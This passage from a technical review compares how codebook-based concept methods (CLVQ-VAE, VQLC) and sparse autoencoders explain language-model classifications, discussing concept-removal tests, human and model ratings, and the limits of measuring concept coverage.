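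Both papers evaluate concepts on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. Their main test removes a concept and measures the effect on the classification. For CLVQ-VAE, it has four steps:

1. Find the token in a sentence that contributes most to the model's prediction, using a standard attribution method.
2. Find the code closest to that token's activation.
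3. Remove the code's direction from the representation of the whole sentence.
4. Measure how much less accurately a small classifier, trained on the unmodified representations, predicts the label.

Removing a selected code's direction from the language model RoBERTa lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 88% to 6%. Accuracy fell only to 62% when another live code's direction was removed, and to 82% when a random direction was removed, so the selected codes matter for the task. But guessing would give 50% on this two-class task, so an accuracy of 6% means that removing the direction flipped most answers. This suggests that the direction represents overall sentiment, a much coarser concept than most readers would hope to find.

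CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more than any of the four methods it was compared with. Yu and colleagues instead measured the change in the model's confidence, and VQLC had the largest effect in 6 of the 9 combinations in their main comparison with two clustering methods.

The other tests measure whether the concepts make sense as explanations. Garg and colleagues had four language models rate how well each concept explained a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, slightly ahead of the other methods but below "fair". Garg and colleagues also showed 14 people word clouds for 19 film-review sentences and asked them to guess the model's prediction from the cloud alone. People guessed correctly 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. In a similar test of VQLC, three language models ranked explanations from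 VQLC and the two clustering methods, and VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations.

### What these evaluations can show about coverage

The tests give some evidence that the concepts are relevant but very little about which concepts are missing, partly because they examine few codes. The human study uses one code per sentence, so its 19 sentences can involve at most 19 of the 400 codes. Yu and colleagues' ranking test uses 50 sentences for each combination, so it can involve at most 50 codes in each.

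The tests also cannot record a missing concept. Every token has a nearest code, so it gets an explanation even if no code fits it well. If the right concept has no code, the nearest code gets a somewhat worse rating, and that rating doesn't show whether the concept was missing or just badly represented.

The scores hardly change with the number of codes. On news topics with RoBERTa, VQLC changed the model's confidence by 0.720 with 200 codes, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800. In CLVQ-VAE, going from 50 codes to 400 more than quadrupled the number in effective use, but accuracy after removing a concept only fell from 7.7% to 6.1%. A codebook could lose most of its nameable concepts and still score well, because a classification task with two or four classes needs only a few broad directions.

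This also limits what we can conclude from Yu and colleagues' test of restarts. Turning restarts off lowered the confidence change only slightly, from 0.729 to 0.714. They don't report how many codes were dead without restarts, so the drop could be small because few codes died or because the test doesn't need many codes.

Garg and colleagues' label purity score has a similar limitation. It measures how often the tokens that select a code come from sentences with the same label, and it averaged 69% on film reviews with RoBERTa, where random assignment would give 50%. The calculation excludes codes with fewer than five tokens, which is reasonable for reducing noise but means that dead and very rare codes don't lower the score.

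Yu and colleagues' comparison with pretrained SAEs comes closest to measuring coverage. They assigned each token to its most active latent and treated the tokens that share a latent as one concept. They then reported an "active rate" on the test set without formally defining it. If it is the share of a method's concepts that occur in the test set, multiplying it by the number of concepts gives:

| Model and dataset | VQLC concepts | Active rate | Active VQLC concepts | SAE concepts | Active rate | Active SAE concepts |
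|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 399 | 89% | 355 | 1,834 | 38% | 688 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 398 | 78% | 310 | 918 | 20% | 183 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 398 | 74% | 294 | 601 | 22% | 130 |
| Gemma, news | 397 | 81% | 320 | 2,788 | 47% | 1,312 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 398 | 80% | 320 | 2,346 | 32% | 745 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 399 | 75% | 300 | 1,583 | 38% | 601 |

On this reading, VQLC has the higher active rate in all six cases, but the SAE has more active concepts in four of them. These counts also understate what the SAE offers a reader, because they include only the most active latent for each token and ignore the others that fire.

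A proper test of coverage would start from a list of concepts made without looking at the dictionary, as Simon and colleagues did with Swiss-Prot. For a language model, the list could include months, countries, grammatical roles, and common and rare technical terms. Researchers could then count how many of these concepts have a matching entry in a codebook and in an SAE of the same size.

### When a concept has no entry

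In a codebook with k = 1, if no code distinguishes between two states, that layer's output doesn't distinguish them either. With k = 8, the combination of codes may still distinguish them, even though no single code's name shows the difference.

A concept missing from one codebook can still be present elsewhere in the model. Tamkin and colleagues tested this in the finite-state-machine model by replacing the codes for one state with those for another and measuring how far the next-token predictions moved toward the new state. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers together moved the predictions almost all the way, but replacing them in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The model therefore stores the state in several places, and a reader has to check all of them before concluding that it is missing.

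A missing latent in an SAE is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the model never depends on the SAE's latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked. Several broader latents together may have represented the rest, or the information may have been in the reconstruction error, where it could still affect the model's answers without appearing in any latent.

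A codebook allows a check that doesn't require naming any codes. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model uses a patient's age when it recommends a treatment. They can take a model with a codebook on every attention head and run two versions of a prompt that differ in a single token, the age. Information about the age can reach later tokens only through those heads. If every head selects the same codes at all later tokens in both versions, the model's predictions there must be identical, so the age had no effect on them. This holds only for the model fine-tuned with codebooks. With an SAE, identical latent activations would not rule out an effect, because the reconstruction errors could still differ.
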